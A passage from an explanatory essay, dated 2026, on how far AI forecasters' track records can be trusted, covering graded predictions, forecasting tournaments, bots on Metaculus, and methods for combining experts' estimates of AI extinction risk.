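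Several of these grades depend on choices the group made afterwards. Progress on METR's time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as the group's forecasting model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph it originally published, which contained an error. The overall figure of 0.65 is an average across categories of prediction. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean is 0.75 and the median is 0.84, but seven of them were about computing power, and the group thought counting each prediction equally would give that subject too much weight.

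The scenario also did badly on how much AI speeds up AI research. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the low grade was due more to the group lowering its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025 than to slow growth since then.

The authors should have expected a pace roughly like this, below 1, since most of their median dates were later than the scenario's. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. He adds that detail makes any story less likely to come true but lets people examine specific claims.

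By October 2026 events had moved closer to the scenario. Todd cites a later update from the group that put the pace at 70–90%, and he considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. The group has graded its own forecasts throughout, but it published the numbers in advance, so anyone can check the grades.

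### What company leaders predicted

The heads of AI companies rarely give probabilities, and they choose when to speak and what to predict. But some of their forecasts are clear enough to check.

| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI, 2024 | AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents "join the workforce" in 2025 | Partly right: useful to programmers, little used by consumers |
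| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong in general; true later at his own company, by its account |
| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, July 2025 | A leap in AI's mathematical ability | Apparently right |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI handles most software engineering within six to 12 months | Open until January 2027 |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tracking website, counts the forecasts by Musk, Altman and Amodei for 2025 as misses. As of September 2026, it had graded five of the 11 forecasts it followed and found only one correct, that AI would win Olympiad gold in 2025. But the site picks the boldest predictions it can find, which fail more often than cautious ones.

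Whether Altman's forecast counts as accurate depends heavily on who grades it. It is listed as a miss in the tracker, but the AI Futures Project judged its own similar prediction, that programming agents would work more like employees, "fairly accurate". Observer (2026) reports that agents for browsing and shopping struggled to find users, while those for coding and research improved enormously. Altman's forecast would therefore have been a better guide for a software company than for a shop.

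Amodei's forecast about code was mainly wrong about timing and scope. Ten months later, Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. He may have exaggerated, and Anthropic is about the most favourable place to look. Other firms were slower. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests assuming that whatever leaders promise within six months will take six to 18. Amodei's forecast fits that rule at Anthropic, but Musk's does not. *2025 in AI predictions* calls Musk's forecast "mostly false" rather than false because AI is far better than people at some things and far worse at others.

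Schmidt predicted AI's leap in mathematics more than a year before OpenAI's announcement, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's success looks less impressive beside other confident forecasts, because so many people make bold predictions about AI that a few will seem prophetic whatever happens. For example, the AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, and none did. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to 100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of that year.

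According to Gizmodo, Amodei also said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That forecast matters more than any in the table, but nobody can call it wrong before the end of 2027.

### Better AI, but few signs of it in the job market

Company leaders' forecasts about jobs have held up worse than their forecasts about technology. Altman warned in 2025 that whole categories of jobs might disappear. In *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*, Thubron quotes him as later saying that OpenAI had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". Amodei said in 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. His forecast runs to 2030, so it can't be judged yet, but by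 2026 he was talking much more about productivity.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* notes that both men changed their tone while their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The economist David Autor thinks they may have noticed that the job market was changing more slowly than they expected, or that saying their product would destroy the economy was bad for business. Wolfe (2026), in *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*, adds that they may have exaggerated their original predictions to attract attention. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, so the change of tone is weak evidence about jobs.

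Better evidence comes from the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre. The Decoder reported that the lab had so far found no major shift in the jobs most exposed to AI. Another study found that programmers' and writers' difficulties began before ChatGPT. Young graduates may be an exception. Observer reports unemployment of 5.7% among recent American graduates in late 2025, compared with 4.4% overall. Technology companies also cut more than 115,000 jobs in the first part of 2026 and often gave AI as the reason. But managers sometimes blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so AI may have caused far fewer of them.

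Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted little disruption to the job market, even though they underestimated what AI would be able to do. They may have been right because they know how slowly firms change, or because two mistakes cancelled out. Someone who expected weak AI and fast adoption would have made the same prediction.

By some measures, however, adoption has been faster than forecast. The panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Revenue, which depends on people paying to use AI, exceeded even the enthusiasts' forecasts in the AI Digest survey. Part of their error came from an outdated figure in the survey, which gave the three companies' revenue as $4.7 billion when OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple each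 year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, far below the $30.4 billion the companies reached.

Customers can spend heavily on AI before it makes them much more productive, so AI revenue can grow quickly while the job market changes little. Having predicted benchmarks or revenue best therefore doesn't make someone a reliable source on how AI will affect employment.

### How much the scores can prove

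People who work on AI or follow it closely have forecast its abilities better than superforecasters, and superforecasters have done better than the public. Extending the recent trend has done better than most people in any of these groups. But the evidence for this ranking is weaker than one would expect from the number of scored questions.

On the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, the experts gave the actual results higher probabilities than the superforecasters did: 2.3 times as high for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad. If the four results were independent, these ratios could be multiplied, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. If the four results are treated as one event, the evidence favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1, the ratio of the two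 groups' averages. The truth is somewhere in between, probably nearer the lower figure. Goldman's point about the guru's followers applies here too, because results with a common cause add less evidence than independent ones.

Almost all the scored forecasts also come from one period, 2022 to 2026, in which AI improved unusually fast. A habitual optimist would have looked like a good forecaster even without understanding AI. The climate questions are a useful check because optimism lost points there. SWE-bench Verified is another, since both the AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* forecast too high a score. A forecaster who had predicted those disappointments as well as the surprises would have a much stronger claim to understand AI, but these comparisons don't identify one.

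The groups also answered different questions at different times. In 2022, the tournament's participants had to forecast up to three years ahead, while the AI Digest respondents forecast one year ahead, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already in use. The AI Digest respondents' better benchmark forecasts may be due as much to the shorter forecast period as to greater knowledge of AI. Company leaders have never had to answer a fixed list of questions, so nobody knows how they would compare.

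The tournament's next large set of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is very little evidence.

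## Does a good track record show whom to trust about the distant future?

The participants in the 2022 tournament forecast events over the next few years and also estimated the risk of various disasters by 2100. If those who did best on the short-range questions had shared a view about 2100, other people would have had some reason to adopt it. But when the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

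Accurate forecasters in the tournament did not tend to think the risk from AI was low, nor did they tend to share the experts' worries. Neither side can therefore cite their accuracy as support, even though superforecasters, who owe their standing to accurate forecasts, gave low estimates of the risk.

However, the institute could only compare short-range accuracy with beliefs about long-term risks, because nobody knows yet whose beliefs about 2100 are accurate. Good short-range forecasters could judge long-term risks much better than others even if the correlation were zero. Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 5%. If good forecasters are as likely to say 4% as 6%, and poor ones are as likely to say 1% as 9%, both groups average 5%. Accuracy and beliefs are then uncorrelated, but anyone who followed a good forecaster would make a smaller error than someone who followed a poor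 one.

Luck could also hide a real link between forecasting skill and risk estimates. If the true correlation were −0.4 and chance accounted for 80% of the variation in people's scores, the expected correlation between scores and risk estimates would be only about −0.18 (−0.4 × √0.2), which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 100 people. The short-range questions were also poorly suited to separating the participants most worried about AI from those least worried, because the two groups had largely agreed about the next decade.

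### One bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky found it hard to devise a test for their dispute about the distant future. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* explains that Christiano expects AI to improve continuously, while Yudkowsky expects a sudden transition around human level. In late 2021 they argued online about whose way of thinking deserved more trust.

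Christiano relied partly on the history of other technologies, most of which had small effects at first. In a transcribed discussion with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers' aeroplane simply flew one day. He said people can fit it into a grand story about travel afterwards, but such stories have rarely helped anyone predict the next surprise. He made an exception for steady graphs when the next threshold is close. Cotra answered that, on Christiano's view, the first flight would not have changed travel much because aircraft needed heavy investment before they mattered.

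Yudkowsky claimed that his own early views on AI had held up better than those of the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he had debated the subject. He also credited Demis Hassabis with predicting that deep learning would work, and Dario Amodei with predicting that larger networks would keep improving. These are successes recalled after the fact, and none comes from a scored set of forecasts.

When two theories differ mainly about the final stage of a process, their supporters can build equally good track records until that stage arrives. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano choose many measures of AI performance and bet on how many would break from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky expected that they would fail to agree on terms. Each believed that his own view fitted the present world, so each would want to bet on the trends continuing and leave the other to bet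 against them.

Payment was another obstacle. Christiano was willing to bet that the world economy would double within some four-year period before any AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky could win only when the catastrophe was already close, leaving him little time to spend the money.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement that events could settle. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records the probabilities they gave to an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

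| Result | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | Yudkowsky, by 2 to 1 |
| No gold by 2025 | 92% | 84% | Christiano, by 1.1 to 1 |

Christiano wrote that his bet with Yudkowsky mostly tested his own intuition about a field in which he had never worked. If the bet had directly tested their views of AI, someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky's view a probability of 67%. One commenter thought observers should instead shift their trust by a factor of only about 1.05, raising 50% to 51%. Christiano largely accepted this, because the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking more than it compared their theories.

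Christiano expected to learn more about AI than about Yudkowsky from the result. He said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems. He had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at only 4%. The systems that reached gold in 2025 solved five of the six problems but missed the last.

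It would take many such bets to show which of two forecasters is better. Christiano measured the evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. A gold medal was worth one bit to Yudkowsky, and a failure would have cost him 0.13. If 16% was the right probability, the average gain from a question like this is

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits.

Odds of 20 to 1 require 4.3 bits of evidence, so Yudkowsky would need nearly 90 independent questions of this kind before we could expect the record to favour him that strongly, even if his probabilities were all correct and Christiano's were always half as high. Larger disagreements would require fewer questions. If Yudkowsky had said 50%, the gold medal alone would have favoured him by about 6 to 1.

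### How many people were in the race?

One commenter in that discussion made a better forecast than Yudkowsky, giving AI a 30% chance of gold, but admitted when asked that it was "just an intuition". The result favours the commenter over Yudkowsky by almost as much as it favours Yudkowsky over Christiano, yet few people would consider it a good enough reason to have the commenter advise governments.

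The more forecasters there are, the more of them will look prescient by luck. From January to April 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus ran a tournament for 173 AI systems that forecast automatically. If each had answered five yes-or-no questions by coin toss, it would have had a 1-in-32 chance of getting them all right. About five of the 173 would have done so, and they would have looked prescient to anyone who saw only their results.

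When Metaculus compared bots with people, it took a step to avoid mistaking luck for skill. It chose the ten best bots by their scores on one set of questions, then tested them as a team on another. Bots that had been lucky on the first set were no more likely than others to be lucky on the second. Even after 297 questions, the scores of the top ten bots were too close for Metaculus to tell which was best.

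It is hard to judge famous AI forecasters fairly by their track records. Hassabis and Amodei run leading AI companies partly because the approach they believed in worked, and few people now remember the predictions of researchers who staked their careers on other approaches. A fair test would have listed all the candidates before anyone knew the results. People could make such a list now to help them decide whom to trust in 2035, but it cannot help with decisions they have to make this year.

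### Weighting forecasters by their past losses

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, but he offered no procedure for using them. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction*, borrows one from machine learning. The novice doesn't choose an expert at all. She combines their forecasts in a weighted average and adjusts the weights as results come in:

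1. She gives every forecaster the same weight.
2. Before each event, she collects their forecasts and uses the weighted average as her own.
3. After the event, she gives each forecaster a loss, such as the squared error that goes into a Brier score.
4. She multiplies each forecaster's weight by e^(−η × loss) and returns to the second step.

The number η controls how much the novice reduces a forecaster's weight for mistakes. Suppose η is 0.7, and after 38 questions one forecaster has a total loss of 4 and another has 7. The first then has e^(0.7 × 3), or about eight times, the weight of the second. If the first now gives an event a 20% chance and the second gives it 60%, the novice's forecast is about 24%.

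She needs no knowledge of the subject, and the method still comes with a guarantee. She suffers a large loss only when the forecasters who hold most of the weight are badly wrong, and those forecasters then lose weight. If every loss is between 0 and 1 and she chooses η to suit the number of questions, her total loss after T questions exceeds that of the best of N forecasters by at most

√((T/2) ln N).

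This holds for any sequence of events, even one an enemy designed to mislead her. Dividing by T gives her largest possible average excess per question.

| Forecasters | Questions | Largest average excess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.06 |

The guarantee is almost useless for ten forecasters and the number of questions the tournament has resolved. If the best forecaster had a Brier score of 0.10, the novice could score as badly as 0.27, which is worse than answering 50% every time. After 1,000 questions, her score could be no worse than about 0.13.

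These are worst cases, and the novice would normally do better. Herrmann notes that the guarantee also depends on how she measures loss. For Brier scores, the same algorithm with η fixed at 0.5 has a total excess loss of at most 2 ln N. With ten forecasters, that limit averages 0.12 per question after 38 questions, which is still large, and less than 0.01 after 1,000.

The guarantee is also only relative to the best forecaster available. Reweighting could not have fixed the tournament's forecasts of AI progress, because nearly all were too low. Herrmann accepts this limit because a non-expert can hardly expect to do better than every expert she consults.

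### When the method helps

Researchers have used methods of this kind to predict wind speeds and the course of diseases. Herrmann thinks they could also help governments, under several conditions. The novice must be able to see for herself what happened. The events must form a sequence, such as inflation in each quarter, so that losses can accumulate. The questions must be so precise that a clairvoyant could answer them without asking what they meant, a test Herrmann takes from Tetlock.

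Where those conditions hold, the method has political advantages. Every group's experts start with equal weight, so a minority whose experts forecast better will gain influence. Opponents also don't have to agree on a theory, because the algorithm uses only their experts' forecasts. Herrmann imagines a climate change denier who predicts temperatures accurately while telling his supporters whatever he likes about the cause.

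Almost none of the conditions hold for a catastrophe by 2100. There is no sequence of such events and no early result from which to calculate a loss. A forecaster who made one 25-year forecast after another would need 950 years to complete 38 of them. If she started a new forecast every year, she would have 38 results in 62 years, but the periods would overlap so much that a single surprise could make most of the forecasts wrong.

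The method also works best when the novice's decision doesn't affect the outcome. Herrmann gives the example of a coastal city dividing its budget between hurricanes and heatwaves, where the spending doesn't make either more likely. Warnings about AI, however, are meant to change what governments do. If a forecaster gives a high risk of disaster and persuades governments to prevent it, the algorithm reduces her weight because the disaster didn't happen. Herrmann suggests asking for a separate forecast under each possible policy. But a government can try only one policy, so nobody would learn whether the forecasts for the others were right.

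Someone could avoid these problems by setting weights on short-range questions and applying them to 2100, but this treats success on one kind of question as evidence of skill on another. Herrmann describes a dishonest version of this mistake. A Green politician expects her party's experts to do well on military and cyber security questions but badly on the environment. She puts all three subjects into one category called "security", so the experts' successes on the first two give them influence over environmental policy. A novice who weights forecasters by their results on elections and oil prices, then asks them about AI in 2100, makes the same mistake in good faith.

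Weighting forecasters by their record on short-term questions would also give them little reason to be honest about 2100. In Herrmann's setting, an expert who lies to influence policy usually loses influence afterward, because his next score is bad and lowers his weight. With a distant question, the bad score comes decades later, if it comes at all. A forecaster could earn a high weight on many short-term questions, exaggerate or play down the long-term risk, and keep his influence for the rest of his career.

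Even the outcome in 2100 would settle very little about which group to trust. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by then at 3%, and its superforecasters put it at 0.38%. If people are still alive, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%, a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour. If AI has killed everyone, the experts will have been closer to the truth, but no one will be alive to use that evidence.

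### Have AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters?

People build track records slowly because they can answer only so many questions. In the Metaculus tournament, bots received a new question every two hours, day and night, and had an hour and a half to answer it. If AI systems forecast as well as the best people, anyone could consult a forecaster with a record of thousands of questions. Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether they do.

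The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat those forecasts by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that beating them would mean less than it seems. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a financial reason to say this, but much of its case comes from participants' comments in the institute's full report.

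They pointed out that the AI systems answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered in 2024, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Many of the questions are about weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgment. The institute also tests several systems every two weeks, and one respondent expected one of them to pass by chance eventually, which is the same problem as with the five lucky coin-tossers.

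Good Judgment added that superforecasters still led the ForecastBench table at the time. It called them almost 50% more accurate than the best AI entrant on questions taken from prediction markets, where the superforecasters scored 0.40 and the AI scored 0.59 (lower is better). Put less dramatically, the superforecasters' score was about a third lower.

Metaculus found a much smaller gap in its own tournament, which avoided some of these problems because people and bots answered the same questions at about the same time. Its team of ten professional forecasters beat the team of ten bots by an average of 1.25 points on 99 questions. This means that the probabilities the people gave to the actual outcomes were, on average, roughly 1.3% higher in relative terms than the bots' probabilities. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the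 time (p = 0.247).

The 95% confidence interval runs from a human lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37, so the result doesn't prove that the teams were equal. But the bots have clearly improved. In the second quarter of 2025, people led by 20 points, with an interval from 11 to 29. People also still did better individually. When Metaculus ranked the professionals and bots together, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot.

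Later in 2026, Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten reported that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, including those in ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. Most of these AI forecasters are specialized systems from forecasting companies. Alexander thinks general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. If he is right about ForecastBench, the superforecasters who expected AI to pass it in 2028 were more than a year too late, underestimating AI's progress even in forecasting, their own field.

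Much of the conflict comes from timing, since Good Judgment was writing in early 2026 and AI systems improved quickly during the year. By late 2026 the best AI systems were probably about as good as the best individual people at questions that resolve within a few months. It is less certain that they can match a team of people who discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment says ForecastBench doesn't test this.

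### From next month to the next century

The Metaculus questions were about things such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in one quarter. Astral Codex Ten discusses how far success on such questions extends to harder ones, based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute.

Policymakers need conditional forecasts, such as how a new law would affect the chance of an accident, more than they need plain predictions. About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. The researchers he spoke to thought the systems had since improved but were still worse than the best superforecasters. Because nobody can rerun real history, the institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations, in which researchers can return to a saved game, change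 one decision and see what would have happened.

AI's own progress is another weak point for forecasters. Alexander cites an underestimate from the summer of 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The institute's researchers told him that asking an AI forecaster to adopt the outlook of people who expect rapid progress doesn't help, because it raises all its estimates without working out what that outlook implies for each question.

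Some forecasters treat these failures as one large mistake with a common cause. If so, a good general record is still the best guide, and forecasters may do better in future. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly works badly for AI. Metaculus builds that method into its own bots by instructing them to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for predicting car deliveries, but a forecaster who earned a high score by following it has not shown that she would recognize an exception.

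Distant forecasts are even harder to test. Three months before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to producing useful forecasts of such risks. Feedback on accuracy is slow, and near-term events that stand in for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The accuracy of Tetlock's political experts fell toward chance within a few years, which is another reason for doubt. Alexander mentions a more encouraging study of forecasts made 25 years ahead, but it tested people, not AI systems.

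In principle, AI offers a new way to test long-range forecasting without waiting decades for the outcome. Researchers could train a system on nothing from the past 25 years, ask it to forecast that period, and score its answers immediately. The test would work only if no information about those years had leaked into the training data. Even then, it would measure only how well the system forecasts a period when no machine could match people at most intellectual work.

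Some habits probably carry over to long-range forecasts. A forecaster who gives 90% to events that happen half the time is likely to be overconfident about 2100 too, so a bad record is a reason to discount someone's certainty. A good record suggests that someone is careful with probabilities, but a forecast about 2100 also requires comparable cases or a theory, which the record doesn't provide.

The tournament's 2030 questions will provide a better test. Their subjects include global temperature, spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and deaths in pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute will then be able to check whether the people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight, the first such comparison for this group. It also plans to see whether the best medium-range forecasters hold distinctive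 views about long-term risk. If they do, those views will deserve somewhat more weight, though the disputed forecasts will not be resolved for another 70 years.

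## What should be done when no forecaster can settle the matter?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can check a forecast about 2100. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk when making these decisions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody has a sound method for producing such estimates.

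They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts in their own decisions. But they think a government that limits people's freedom owes those people an explanation, and should not rely on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If a forecaster's number leads a government to ban the open release of AI models, the forecaster has to explain that number, unlike someone who gives odds on a horse race.

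### Three ways to justify a probability

Inductive estimates use past cases. A car insurer looks at the accident records of similar drivers, and its estimate might change by 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar. The choice of cases is harder for political events. Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have looked at animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. They admit that forecasts of AI extinction differ from other forecasts in degree, not in kind, but they don't specify how poor a comparison has to be before a government should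 ignore it.

Deductive estimates come from a theory of how something works. Narayanan and Kapoor think this approach succeeds for only one extinction risk, asteroids, with help from past observations. Scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they can estimate how often much larger asteroids hit the Earth from the relationship between size and frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, they still wouldn't know from this whether people could control it.

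That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates at least 100 times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might engage in, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

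They also argue that track records cannot show who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts to reliably tell from Brier scores which forecaster was better.

That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, and a simpler check needs far fewer questions. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, she has probably exaggerated, because if 1% were right there would be only about a 5% chance of that result. A record like this can show that someone exaggerates rare dangers in general, but not whether she exaggerates the danger from AI.

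Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. If governments must use some estimate, they prefer the superforecasters', because experts usually forecast worse. That preference has less support now than in 2024, because the tournament's later results showed that the two groups forecast equally well overall and the experts did better on AI.

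### What a refusal implies

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government still has to decide whether to act, and whether acting makes sense depends on how high the risk is. Suppose a precaution costs $3 billion and is certain to prevent a $100 billion loss. The precaution costs less than the expected loss if the probability of that loss is above 3%. A government that rejects the precaution to save money is acting as if the probability were lower than that.

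*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* makes a similar complaint, that many AI researchers have no settled belief that AGI will go well but assume it will until they see overwhelming evidence to the contrary. The post's example is from the start of the covid pandemic, when a journalist who put the chance of a devastating pandemic at 10% could have made that the headline instead of writing about panic on social media.

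Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader of their essay thought that their own argument also undermined this claim. If nobody can estimate that risk, the reader asked, how can they be confident about what would raise it?

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a refusal doesn't always imply a probability. A government might turn down a precaution because it doubts the precaution would work, or because it thinks it has no right to impose it. Another reader argued that the chance of an asteroid strike if nobody intervenes is a clear idea, but that "nobody intervenes" is hard to define for AI, because AI companies try to make their systems controllable as part of selling them. A policymaker needs to know how much a policy would reduce the risk, and a headline probability doesn't include that. If the precaution above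 worked only half the time, for example, it would be worth taking only if the risk was above 6%.

The reply does show that doing nothing needs to be justified too. It also makes the question easier, because a government only has to decide whether the risk is above or below 3%.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Protection against cyberattacks is a plausible example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists measures such as offline backups, regular searches for weaknesses, and logins that require more than a password. These help against human hackers whatever AI turns out to do, though the report found little evidence of how well such measures work against AI.

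The weakness of this approach is that the lowest risk estimate alone can rule out a policy. A precaution that costs 0.5 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth taking if the risk is 1% or 20%, but not if it is negligible. A government that required a benefit under every estimate would reject any measure whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe, however little it cost. The reader who questioned their confidence suggested also requiring policies to do more good than harm if the risk is high.

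### Averaging an optimist and a pessimist

A government that does want to use experts' estimates has to combine them somehow. Suppose an optimistic expert puts the chance of the loss at 1% and a pessimistic one puts it at 20%. The optimist would turn down the precaution that costs 3, and the pessimist would buy it.

The simplest method is the arithmetic mean, which gives (1 + 20)/2 = 10.5%. That is well above 3%, so the precaution is worth buying. It would be worth buying even for someone who trusted the pessimist much less. If the pessimist gets a share w of the weight, the combined estimate is 20w + (1 − w) per cent, which is above 3% whenever

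w > 2/19, or about 10.5%.

(This matches the mean only by coincidence.) Someone who thinks the pessimist has only a one-in-five chance of being right should therefore still pay. In this case the experts' dispute doesn't have to be settled.

The arithmetic mean responds too little to differences between small probabilities. If the optimist finds strong evidence of safety and cuts her estimate from 1% to 0.001%, the mean falls only from 10.5% to 10%.

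With two experts the median is the same as the mean, but in larger groups a few wild guesses barely affect the median. Taking the median made the tournament's forecasts considerably more accurate overall. But the median can fail to reflect the views of a serious minority. If three experts say 1% and two say 20%, the median is 1%, and it would still be 1% if those two said 90%.

The geometric mean of odds is a third method. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so the optimist's are 1/99 and the pessimist's are 1/4. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives

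√(1/99 × 1/4) ≈ 0.050,

which converts back to a probability of about 4.8%. This method handles new evidence neatly. If a discovery triples each expert's odds, it also triples the combined odds. The method has also done slightly better in practice. On 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, with more weight on recent forecasts, it had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean.

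But one very low estimate can dominate the average. If the optimist said one in a billion, the geometric mean of the two advisers' odds would be about 1 in 63,000, and the government would reject the precaution even though the other adviser put the danger at 20%.

The best way to combine experts' forecasts depends on why they disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. It favours the arithmetic mean, which is 5.5% here, while the geometric mean is 3.2%. The arithmetic mean is right if only one expert's theory is correct and each is equally likely to be the correct one. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are competent and each has evidence the other lacks. Disputes about AI risk are probably closer to the first case, since Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement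 they studied to different assumptions about how the world works.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that any mean can mislead when estimates differ by factors of ten or more. He puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but would rather emphasize that it is more likely than not to be below 3%. That describes his results fairly, but it can be a bad guide to buying protection. If the optimist in the example has a 75% chance of being right, the risk is probably only 1%, but the average is still about 5.8%. The precaution is worth its price because of the 25% chance that the pessimist is right.

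None of these methods corrects a bias that all the forecasters share, which is another of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections.

### When the precaution costs more

The precaution was easy to justify at a cost of 3. The table shows what happens at other costs, with everything else the same.

| Cost | Weight the pessimist needs | Worth buying at 10.5% (arithmetic mean)? | Worth buying at 4.8% (geometric mean)? |
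|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 10.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 37% | Yes | No |
| 15 | 74% | No | No |
| 25 | Not worth buying at any weight | No | No |

The government's decision depends on how it averages the forecasts if the cost is 8, but on which forecaster it believes if the cost is 15. At 15, the pessimist would still pay, but anyone else would need to be about 74% sure that the pessimist is right, and no forecaster's record justifies that much trust in predictions about the distant future.

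These thresholds also depend on the size of the loss, which people dispute as much as its probability. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the pessimist would need less than 3% of the weight to justify spending 15. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some people count every life that might ever exist as part of the loss from extinction, so even a tiny risk justifies almost any sacrifice. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything they would give up by believing.

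### Deciding without a single probability

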